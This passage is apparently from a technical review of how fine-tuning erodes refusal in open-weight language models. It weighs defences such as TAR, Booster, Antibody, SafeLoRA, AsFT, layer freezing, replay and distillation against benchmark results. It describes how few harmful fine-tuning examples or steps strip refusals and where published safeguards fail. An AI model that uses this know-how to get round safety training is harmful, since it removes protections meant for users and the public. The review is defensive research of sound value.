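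Hossain and colleagues also compared aligned models with their pretrained versions to see whether alignment training leaves any lasting resistance. After malicious tampering, aligned Qwen3-4B was less harmful than its pretrained version, with an average score of 0.76 against 0.84, and the other Qwen3 sizes showed similar patterns. The aligned Llama 3 models, however, usually ended up more harmful than the pretrained ones, most clearly at 1 billion weights.

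The way StrongREJECT combines refusal with quality explains part of this. A refusal scores zero, so a model's average is roughly

$$\text{score} \approx (1 - \rho) \times q$$

where $\rho$ is the refusal rate and $q$ the average quality of the harmful answers that the model does give. Two models that both refuse 10% of requests would score 0.63 and 0.81 if their answers averaged 0.7 and 0.9 in quality. When Hossain and colleagues examined the components of the score, they found that aligned and pretrained Llama models refused about equally often after tampering, and the aligned ones wrote better harmful answers. The aligned Qwen models refused more often and also answered less well. Only the Qwen result is therefore evidence that alignment training left some refusal behind.

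These models are close enough that they could easily rank differently on another test, because changes in StrongREJECT scores correlated only moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with changes on three other harmfulness tests. The study also leaves out the Gemma family and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models.

### Whether size helps

The same studies allow five comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, fine-tuned on the same number of harmful examples. The OLMo figures come from Lee and colleagues, the Gemma and Qwen2.5 figures from Asif and Amiri's AdvBench results, and the Qwen3 and Llama figures from Hossain and colleagues.

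| Family and sizes | Harmful examples | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7B and 13B | 10 | Runs that lost refusal | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 10 | Harmfulness rate | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 10 | Harmfulness rate | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 64 | StrongREJECT | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3, 8B and 70B | 64 | StrongREJECT | 0.83 | 0.93 |

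The larger OLMo model lost its refusals sooner, though its threshold was slightly above ten examples in a separate set of runs. The larger Gemma and Qwen2.5 models did better by about three points, which is too little to rule out chance. The 32B and 70B models ended with higher harmfulness scores than their 8B relatives, but this doesn't show that they refused less, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to better answers and larger models write better answers. After another form of harmful training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89.

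Larger models generally changed more in Bowen and colleagues' 24-model experiment, which does not suggest that size protects refusal. Size may help a little when the data are harmless. Of the four models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, only the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, rose in average harmfulness over the whole run. In *SKIN-DEEP*, though, Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all resisted five harmless examples, and refusal collapsed in all of them at ten. These results do not justify choosing a larger model to make refusal last longer, and if it does stop refusing, its harmful answers are likely to be more useful than a smaller model's.

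### Predicting the loss before fine-tuning

*SKIN-DEEP* proposes the Geometric Fragility Score to predict which models will lose their refusals. Teams can compute it from a model's activations without training anything, but they need both the aligned model and the pretrained model it came from. If the score predicts well, it would spare teams a good deal of testing.

The researchers put 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts of matched length through both models. At each layer they looked for the direction along which the aligned model's activations vary a great deal and the pretrained model's vary little, since alignment training presumably produced that difference. They then measured how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts lie along this direction, using Cohen's $d$, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The score adds up the layers:

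$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\, |d_\ell| \left(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $v_\ell$ the direction found at layer $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ the refusal direction at the same layer. The factor $\ell/L$ gives later layers more weight. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A layer therefore adds most to the score when it separates harmful from harmless prompts along a direction unrelated to refusal.

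For a layer three quarters of the way up with a separation of 3, a cosine of 0.2 adds 0.75 × 3 × 0.8, or 1.8, to the total, while a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.9. A higher total is supposed to mean more fragile refusal, but the paper doesn't show that a close match with the refusal direction protects a model.

#### How thin the evidence is

*SKIN-DEEP* ranks 16 models, with scores from 0.16 for Mistral-Nemo-12B to 2.33 for Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B. The four models labelled as trained with DPO rank highest. Three of them belong to the Mistral family, so the ranking can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the starting model.

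The researchers fine-tuned only seven of the 16 on harmless data, and five of those seven were safe at the start. Among the five, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score, 1.32, and was the only one that still refused anything after 200 examples. The case that the score predicts durability rests on that single match, which would happen by chance a fifth of the time if the two were unrelated. Gemma had complied with every request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, so a study that stopped at 150 would have found no difference to predict.

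Four of the ranked models also appear in the experiment with harmful examples, which gives a second, independent check:

| Model | Fragility score | Harmful examples at which all three runs had lost refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.29 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.90 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.60 | 5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.96 | 5 |

The two models that the score rates most fragile kept refusing longest, the opposite of what it predicts. Four models are too few to refute the score, which was designed for harmless data, but this result gives no reason to use it.

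The score has practical problems too. It is a sum over layers, so a model with more layers scores higher even if each layer looks the same. The layer weights add up to 16.5 in a 32-layer model and 24.5 in a 48-layer one. The score also depends on whether prompts use the model's chat format or bare text, so scores from the two formats aren't comparable.

The published numbers are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A score of 1.60 for the 32-layer Llama model implies a contribution of about 0.1 per unit of weight, but the paper reports a separation of about 3.2 for that model on held-out prompts. The published scores may be weighted averages instead of sums, so a team trying the measure should recompute every model's score itself. The paper describes its result as an association among a few models and does not claim to offer a calibrated forecast.

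### Deeper alignment

Developers can try to make refusal more resistant to fine-tuning before they release a model. For open-weight models, this is the only protection that stays with the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can skip the safeguards the developer recommends during or after fine-tuning.

Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that alignment training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. To extend its effect further, they proposed training on answers that begin to comply and then turn into a refusal, which ordinary alignment data leave out, so that the model can stop at many points in an answer instead of only at the start.

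Being able to turn back partway through a harmful answer might protect a model, but fine-tuning could still erode that ability. Suppose a model has started a 100-token harmful answer and has a 5% chance of turning back at each token. It will finish the answer only 0.6% of the time. If fine-tuning cuts that chance to 0.5%, the model will finish 61% of the time. Harmful examples contain whole answers, so training on them lowers the chance of turning back throughout the answer, including at the opening.

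The evidence that deeper alignment, which suppresses unsafe tokens well into the answer, preserves refusal through later fine-tuning is indirect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured stronger suppression of this kind, but that is little evidence that refusal lasts. The cruder approach of adding refusal examples did little for Guo and colleagues' Llama model, which still gave harmful answers more than half the time after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

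When Lee and colleagues froze some layers, fine-tuning still eroded refusal by changing the others. It may get around a longer protected opening of the response in a similar way.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Some developers simulate harmful fine-tuning during alignment training. The best known of these methods is TAR, which makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, and checks how well the copy has learned them. It then adjusts the original so that the next copy will learn less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the paper that introduced TAR, reports that adversaries can't remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and describes TAR as the first method to withstand the paper's tests.

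Hossain and colleagues later tested TAR by running their full search against the model its developers had released. That model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, the largest improvement among the five hardened models they tested. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight percentage points of the loss came from ignoring the required answer format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves with its default settings, the average score after malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and didn't change on two other models.

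Booster replaces the full rehearsal with a single step. It adds a penalty to the usual alignment loss:

$$L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \lambda \left[ L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta - \rho\, \hat{g}) \right]$$

$L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the loss on refusals, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers, which is large when the model gives them low probability. The unit vector $\hat{g}$ points along the gradient of the harmful loss, $\rho$ is the length of the simulated step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures how much one harmful step would lower the harmful loss. If the loss would fall from 6 to 4, the penalty is 2, and alignment training tries to bring that penalty close to zero.

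*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same penalty but adjusts its strength at every step, so that it acts only when refusal training isn't already making the harmful loss flat enough. It also trains the model to keep refusing after the simulated step. The rest of the method gives less weight to examples that look harmful during fine-tuning on the user's data, so only a provider that runs the fine-tuning can apply that part.

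Nguyen and colleagues compared these methods on three models that they had aligned themselves. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 800 GSM8K maths problems and 200 harmful examples. Training ran for 20 epochs, or about 1,250 gradient steps at a batch size of 16. For 699 harmful requests, the table gives the share of answers that a moderation model flagged.

| Starting model | Ordinary alignment | Booster | Antibody |
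|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 14.5% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.1% | 22.1% | 0.9% |

Antibody's results depend heavily on the part of the method applied during fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, its flattening penalty alone lowered the rate from 23.9% to 13.0%, compared with 9.1% for Booster, an older method. An open-weight developer that adopted only the penalty would have gained less than from Booster.

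Even a model with no special protection gave harmful answers only a quarter of the time after 200 harmful examples, while in other studies 100 examples or fewer removed nearly all refusals. That test used a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate that Lee and colleagues used for LoRA. Booster's protection weakened quickly as Nguyen and colleagues raised the learning rate or increased the epochs from 10 to 100. Antibody kept harmful answers below 10% over that range of epochs, but harmful answers began to rise markedly at a learning rate of 0.0001. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary tasks at 0.0002.

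Antibody also did much worse on general instructions than on maths. After 100 epochs of training on 700 examples, its harmful share was 24.2%, compared with 36.9% for Booster and 39.5% for ordinary alignment, in a single run.

These results fit how the penalties work. Booster and Antibody simulate a single short fine-tuning step, so they flatten the loss only in a small region around the released weights. A longer run or a larger learning rate moves the weights out of that region, where alignment training did not measure how easily the model learns harmful answers.

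In Hossain and colleagues' full search, Booster's average score after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then tested a much weaker attack, with at most 64 gradient steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the protections for it. At a batch size of 16, that would be at most about 1,000 examples, about 20 of them harmful.

At this dose, Booster lowered the score after training from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength LoRA run, every protected model scored 0.82 or above. Simulated fine-tuning can therefore help when a customer's short run includes a few bad examples, at least on some models, but it does very little against someone who keeps training.

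### Changing how the model represents harmful content

A related group of methods alters the activations that harmful content produces. Nguyen and colleagues describe RepNoise (representation noising) as pushing the activations for harmful text towards random noise. Fine-tuning would then have little harmful information to build on. Vaccine is milder and trains the model to behave properly despite disturbances to its internal activations, so that the drift caused by harmful fine-tuning does less damage. Circuit breakers, also called representation routing, disrupt harmful activations as they form, and CRL extends this idea with a different training objective.

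In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, Vaccine gave almost no more protection than ordinary alignment. After Vaccine, 23.6% of the Llama model's answers were harmful, compared with 23.9% after ordinary alignment. Averaged over four fine-tuning tasks, Vaccine did worse, with 40.9% of answers harmful compared with 33.6% after ordinary alignment.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the released CRL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept its general ability and had a harmfulness score of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the original. That reduction of about a quarter might be worth having for a company worried only about fine-tuning on its own harmless data, but both models averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering. Two other methods in the benchmark, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and malicious tampering still raised the average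 harmfulness score to at least 0.70.

Hossain and colleagues didn't retest RepNoise, so their results can't show how many fine-tuning steps it withstands. It probably has the same weakness as the methods they did retest, since the developer can scramble activations only for harmful text that resembles the training examples.

### What independent retests found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined several safeguards that their developers said could withstand fine-tuning. They accepted that such methods could raise an adversary's costs, but warned against relying on them too much in their current state.

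According to a later review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their protections resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning steps. The best protections last for several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

Even "several hundred steps" is a loose measure, because steps differ in size and in how much harmful data each batch contains. A developer that says its model withstood 500 steps should also give the learning rate, batch size, share of harmful data and training method, and say whether anyone searched for settings that break the protection. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster looked strong at one learning rate but weak at a higher one.

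Tests should also measure how well a model answers general questions. The TAR model lost more than half of its score on these, and few teams would deploy it after such a loss, but a test that measured only harmful answers would show a clear improvement.

### Filtering what the model learns

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, whereas the methods described so far try to keep a model from using what it knows. Fine-tuning can still remove the refusal as easily as before, but the resulting model doesn't know the answer. For instance, if OpenAI had left Dr. Seuss out of GPT-3.5 Turbo's pretraining data, fine-tuning would have made the model willing to recite the book, but it wouldn't have known the text.

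Filtering specialist knowledge out of the training data should hold up better against fine-tuning than refusal training does, because a few examples can remove a refusal but can't teach a large body of knowledge. Someone who wants the knowledge back has to find it and train the model on a lot of it, or supply it in the prompt.

Filtering training data leaves refusal as fragile as before, since alignment training still teaches refusal in the usual way. Filtering also suits only some kinds of harm. A model needs rare technical knowledge to help with a biological weapon, but it needs only ordinary fluency to write a threatening letter or a fraudulent email, and no developer could filter that out. Hossain and colleagues treat filtering as a separate kind of safeguard and test only refusal.

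An assessor who receives a filtered model therefore needs to test both its refusal and its knowledge of the filtered subjects. The model will probably do poorly on a refusal test after fine-tuning, and that result alone would make it look no safer than any other model. The knowledge test shows whether the model can cause harm in those subjects once it stops refusing. The assessor should compare both results with the starting model's, because fine-tuning on a company's own technical documents could restore some of the missing knowledge.

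### What developers disclose

Teams can rarely look up how long a model's refusals last. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that the leading developers of open-weight models run rigorous safety tests on models with their safeguards removed. It adds that Meta generally publishes no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

A team with two or three candidate models can fill part of the gap with a trial. It can fine-tune each model on the same sample of the team's own data with the same settings, save several checkpoints during training, and compare refusal rates at each one. The trial should run at least as long as the planned training, because the model that refuses most often after ten steps may not do so after a thousand. The trial won't show which model would best resist deliberate tampering, but TamperBench's results suggest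 there may be little difference between them.

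## How to keep refusal while fine-tuning

After choosing a starting model, a team can protect or repair its refusals by adding examples to the training set, limiting how the weights move, changing the system prompt, or editing the finished weights. These methods suit accidental damage, where a team wants the model to keep refusing but trains on ordinary data that may contain a few harmful examples. They help much less against someone who chooses the data and settings to remove refusal, since that person can leave the protections out.

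### Adding refusal examples

Ordinary fine-tuning does not reward a model for continuing to refuse. One remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, so that the loss rises if the model starts to comply with them. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing refusal examples from a public collection into three of their training sets. The table gives the harmfulness rate on their 330 test requests, with the number of added refusal examples in brackets.

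| Training data | Starting model | None added | Fewest | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| Ten persona examples | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Adding 50 refusal examples to 100 harmful ones prevented most of the damage, but adding another 50 prevented only 11 more harmful answers. With Alpaca, the improvement leveled off at about ten points. The rates for 500 and 1,000 refusal examples differ by eight answers out of 330, which is probably due to chance.

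None of the mixed runs returned to the starting model's rate. Qi and colleagues expected this because the developer had aligned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which a few supervised examples may not match. The amount of refusal training may also matter. A thousand refusal examples make up only 2% of the Alpaca mixture, and the model saw each of them once.

This is the only training-time protection that a customer of a closed fine-tuning service can apply without the provider's help. It costs almost nothing, but it can teach the model to refuse too much.

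### Replay and distillation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured both sides of that trade-off by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks in a row. The tasks were completing computer code, summarising news in German, and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each. In the protected runs, they added the same 500 examples to every task, a technique called replay. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer.

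The extra examples can enter the loss in two ways:

$$L = \text{CE}(X, Y) + \beta \, \text{CE}(X_r, Y_r) + \alpha \, \text{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss (CE) on the task examples $X$ and their answers $Y$, which averages $-\log p$ over the tokens of the answer. The second term is the same loss on the replay examples $X_r$ and their written answers $Y_r$, so it trains the model to give those refusals and helpful answers. The third term is for distillation, and penalises the mean squared difference between the raw scores $f_\theta(X_r)$ that the model now gives to every possible next token and the scores $Z_r$ that the starting model gave.

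The two added terms have different targets. Suppose the starting model refuses a borderline request with probability 0.6. If the replay set pairs a similar request with a refusal, the second term pushes that probability towards 1, while the third pushes it towards 0.6.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1, which gives plain fine-tuning, replay alone, distillation alone, or both. The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The harmful answers are responses to 240 HarmBench requests, and the other columns show the share of harmless prompts the model refused.

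| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: over-refusal, XSTest | Mistral: over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: over-refusal, XSTest | Llama: over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
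| Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Relative to the starting model, replay lowered Mistral's rate of harmful answers by 51.1 points but raised its over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 53.4 points. Distillation changed the same two measures by 5.4 and 5.1 points from the starting model. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the team's actual alternative, distillation lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 23 points on Mistral and 33 on Llama.

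Distillation is therefore only as good as the model it copies. The original Mistral model gave harmful answers to half of the requests, and distillation preserved that behavior. On Llama, distillation preserved good refusals but also a habit of refusing difficult harmless prompts, which plain fine-tuning had almost removed. A team that wants to remove that habit would have to accept the extra harmful answers that come with plain fine-tuning, or use more helpful examples to teach the model to distinguish difficult harmless prompts from harmful ones.

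Changing the mix of replay examples can reduce over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried an even split of refusals and helpful answers on Mistral, with both added terms switched on and in two task orders. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 and 15 points, while harmful answers rose by 6 points in one order and 1 in the other. They didn't vary the number of replay examples, so it's unclear from their results whether 100 would have worked as well as 500.

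The protections did little harm to task performance. Mistral's average score for code completion ended between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method, and the replay runs lost slightly less performance on earlier tasks than plain fine-tuning did. A team that tested only code, summaries and science questions would therefore miss over-refusal, such as the seven-to-one difference between replay and plain fine-tuning on Llama's XSTest prompts.

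#### Training on several tasks in a row

Task order affected how much refusal plain fine-tuning removed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried all six orders, and Llama's final share of harmful answers ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. The worst results came when science questions were last. For Mistral, the range was 57.9% to 76.2%.

Protecting refusal during fine-tuning matters far more than choosing the order of tasks. With replay and distillation together, the rate of harmful answers across the six orders ended between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama and between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral. Keeping to a single kind of task didn't prevent the damage. When training on 5,000 code examples was split into three successive rounds, the rate still rose by 22.9 points on Llama and 17.5 on Mistral.

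They also ran Gemma-2-9B through one task order. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 15.4% after plain fine-tuning but stayed at 2.1% with distillation. The experiments covered only three models, relied on automatic judges to label every answer, and used only harmless task data. A team whose data contain harmful examples would need the replay set to do more than it did in these experiments.

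### Limiting how the weights move

Another group of methods leaves the data alone and restricts the change in the weights. SafeLoRA, from 2024, does this after training. For each matrix that LoRA adapted, it takes the difference between the aligned and pretrained versions of the model, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}$, and builds

$$P = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. Multiplying the LoRA change $\Delta W$ by $P$ keeps mainly the part that lies along the directions in which alignment training moved the weights. If $\Delta W$ and $P\Delta W$ already point in nearly the same direction, the software leaves the change as it is. If their similarity is at or below a threshold $\tau$, it replaces $\Delta W$ with $P\Delta W$. A threshold of 1 replaces practically all of them.

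SafeLoRA needs no safety data or further training, but it needs the pretrained weights, which some developers never release. It also discards part of what the model learned during fine-tuning.

#### What SafeLoRA costs in accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured that loss on their four harmless tasks. They compared the most accurate plain LoRA version with two SafeLoRA versions, one chosen for accuracy and the other for the lowest harmfulness rate. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then harmfulness for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at a harmfulness rate of 5.1%.

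| Task | Starting accuracy | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.9% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Science10k | 48.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| ARC | 76.4% | 85.6% / 6.5% | 85.6% / 5.2% | 82.8% / 1.8% |
| BoolQ | 72.0% | 90.8% / 7.8% | 90.7% / 10.0% | 90.4% / 7.1% |

The maths result shows how a safety score alone can make a method look better than it is. The least harmful version had a harmfulness rate of 2.5%, but its maths accuracy was only 4 points above the starting model's, compared with a gain of 23 points for plain LoRA. The version chosen for accuracy scored less than a point below plain LoRA and still halved the harmfulness rate.

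On the science questions, SafeLoRA lost at least 4 points of accuracy, and the version chosen for accuracy was more harmful than plain LoRA. Llama-3.2-1B lost about 8 points in its most accurate version and 9 in its least harmful one. SafeLoRA raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.8% to 81.6% and slightly lowered its harmfulness, but on the science questions it made the model less accurate and more harmful.

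Except for Qwen models on ARC, these harmfulness rates started low enough that the gains are a few points. When fine-tuning has done more damage, SafeLoRA's results depend heavily on its threshold. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their plain runs at a threshold of 0.5, Llama's harmful answers fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but its over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral got no benefit at that threshold. In one task order, raising the threshold to 1 cut Mistral's harmful answers from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the starting model's rate. They didn't measure how much of their performance on the three tasks the models kept.

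Lee and colleagues built a similar projection and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. At a threshold of 0.5, the model refused at most 4% of harmful requests. At a threshold of 1, it refused 80% to 96%, but the remaining weight change was only 8% to 17% of its original size. To test whether the projection worked simply by undoing most of the training, they also shrank the original change to the same size without altering its direction. The model then refused 28% to 78% of harmful requests. The direction clearly matters, but a good part of the benefit comes from having less fine-tuning left in the model.

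#### Penalising the change during training

*AsFT* applies a related idea while the model is still learning. It splits the weight change into a part along the alignment direction, meaning the difference between the aligned and pretrained weights, and a part perpendicular to it. The loss then penalises the perpendicular part:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W \rVert^2$$

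$C$ projects a weight change onto the alignment direction and $I$ is the identity matrix, so $(I - C)\Delta W$ is the part of the change that the projection leaves out. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies throughout training, the model can learn the task while keeping that part small, whereas SafeLoRA removes parts of the weight change after training.

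*AsFT* tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA for 10 epochs on 1,000 examples, some of them harmful. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests for each number of harmful training examples. The last column gives accuracy on the intended task, averaged over the five mixtures.

| Method | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
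| Plain LoRA | 2.4 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 24.4 | 46.8 | 83.3% |
| Added safety examples | 1.6 | 15.6 | 16.8 | 25.6 | 21.2 | 83.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 81.0% |
| AsFT | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 83.8% |

AsFT kept unsafe answers below 7% at every number of harmful examples tested and didn't reduce accuracy. SafeLoRA did about as well with up to 150 harmful examples but failed at 200. Adding safety examples had almost no effect until there were 200 harmful examples, a much weaker result than for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

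However, the unprotected model was unusually robust here. A hundred harmful examples took it to only 17.6%, while the same number removed nearly all refusals from every model in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used a learning rate four times as high. The table therefore compares the methods under fairly gentle training and doesn't establish that AsFT would still work at more damaging settings.

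The geometric argument for the penalty is also weaker than the results. *AsFT* found that weight changes from harmful data had a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random changes. Both numbers are almost zero, because in a space with so many dimensions nearly every change is close to perpendicular to any given direction, including changes that teach a useful task. The penalty may work largely by limiting weight changes in every direction. A fair test would compare it with a plain penalty on the total size of the change, tuned to the same task accuracy.

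#### Adjusting the penalty as training goes on

A constant penalty limits learning from useful and harmful examples alike. Adaptive regularisation instead varies the penalty's strength. It estimates how risky each batch of examples is, keeps the model close to its original behaviour on risky batches, and lets it learn more freely from the rest.

With this approach, Goel and colleagues kept harmful answers below 10% after training their models on openly harmful data. The fixed penalty they compared it with failed at higher learning rates.

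Adaptive regularisation depends on identifying risky batches. That is realistic for openly harmful examples, since even a badly damaged model's activations still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well. But the method has no obvious way to spot the harmless outliers that Guan and colleagues found, because nothing in them looks harmful.

### Freezing layers

A simpler restriction keeps some layers fixed. Researchers have found signs that a model's middle layers are largely responsible for recognising malicious requests, and a 2025 method called safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) blocks updates to those layers. Lee and colleagues tested the general idea on six models by freezing every layer up to the depth at which activation patching had restored refusal, then repeating the training. On Llama-3.1-8B, this meant freezing layers 0 to 17 out of 32.

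The test with mixed data is the most useful for an ordinary team. Each set had 100 examples, and the model refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests before training, across three runs.

| Harmful examples out of 100 | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Unsafe answers, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 8–16% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 42–66% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 64–86% |

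With five harmful examples, freezing layers preserved most of the model's refusals, though unsafe answers still rose from 4–5% in the starting model to 8–16%. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network left refusal at 2–6%, so the position of the frozen layers matters with this few harmful examples. The model with frozen layers learned its harmless task nearly as well, with a final loss on unseen answers of 1.52–1.56, compared with 1.44–1.53 when nothing was frozen.

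Fifteen harmful examples were enough to defeat the protection from freezing, so the number of harmful examples is the figure for a team to remember. With only harmful data, the frozen Llama model still refused after ten examples, but its refusal had collapsed by 25. Lee and colleagues describe the method as helping a customer whose data are accidentally a few percent harmful. That is a handful of examples in a set of 100 but 150 or more in a set of 5,000, and nothing in these results suggests that freezing would preserve refusal at that number.

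Results on other models were mixed when there were few harmful examples. After 25 such examples, OLMo-2-7B with frozen layers refused 95% to 98% of harmful requests, compared with 10% to 18% without freezing. Qwen2.5-14B refused 33% to 60% and Tulu-3-8B 21% to 52%. For Yi-1.5-9B, freezing layers at the other end of the model worked nearly as well, so the choice of layers explains little there. At 100 examples, the protection failed on all six models. Freezing the layers recommended for SPPFT also failed on the four models where Lee and colleagues tried it. The original evaluation of SPPFT used ordinary instruction data and data with hidden triggers, which are easier tests than openly harmful examples.

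When researchers froze every layer except the last and fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90% to 96% of harmful requests, and OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73%. Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi fell to 13% or lower under the same restriction. A team using this method would also have to check whether training one layer is enough for the model to learn its task.

### Changing the prompt

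Fine-tuning makes particular answers more likely after a particular system prompt and message format. Using a different prompt at deployment may therefore weaken the effects of fine-tuning, including the loss of refusal. For this reason, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends training without a safety prompt (a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests) and adding one at deployment.

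Using a system prompt to preserve refusal requires no access to the weights, so customers of closed services can do it too. Accuracy and over-refusal both need testing with the prompt in place, because it may reduce the gains from fine-tuning along with the damage to refusal, or make the model refuse too much. The prompt protects only the deployments that include it. Anyone who can replace it can use the fine-tuned model without that protection, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples is known to change answers to requests of every kind. The prompt is therefore better used alongside other protections than in place of them.

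### Repair after training

Refusal examples work much better after fine-tuning than before it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten refusal examples after harmless training did more to keep a Llama model refusing than thousands before it. This is probably because harmless fine-tuning undoes earlier refusal training, while no later training undoes the effect of examples added at the end. Guo and colleagues didn't report whether the repaired models refused too many harmless requests, which the results from replay suggest is important to measure.

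A repair can also work on the weights directly, without any data. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest components of the LoRA change, and this repair carried over to other tests. Averaged over 12 runs on three models, the repaired models refused 94% of AdvBench requests, 81% of HarmBench requests and 82% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 96%, 88% and 94% for the original models. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 1%.

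The repair worked less well under ordinary changes to the training. It recovered 99% of the original refusal rate when Lee and colleagues adapted only the four attention matrices in each layer, but 74% when they adapted seven kinds of matrix, and longer training reduced recovery further. Their detector, which looked for a warning sign in the shape of the weight change, flagged only 3 of the 14 failed repairs, so a team has to run the refusal test again after any repair.

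Removing components also undoes some of the improvement from fine-tuning. In nine runs that mixed harmful and harmless examples, removing four components restored refusal to at least 98% every time. The smallest removal that restored refusal, between one and four components, kept 98% of the improvement in the probability the model gave to the correct answers. But it kept only 28% of the improvement in the model's written answers, measured by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answers.

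### Deliberate damage

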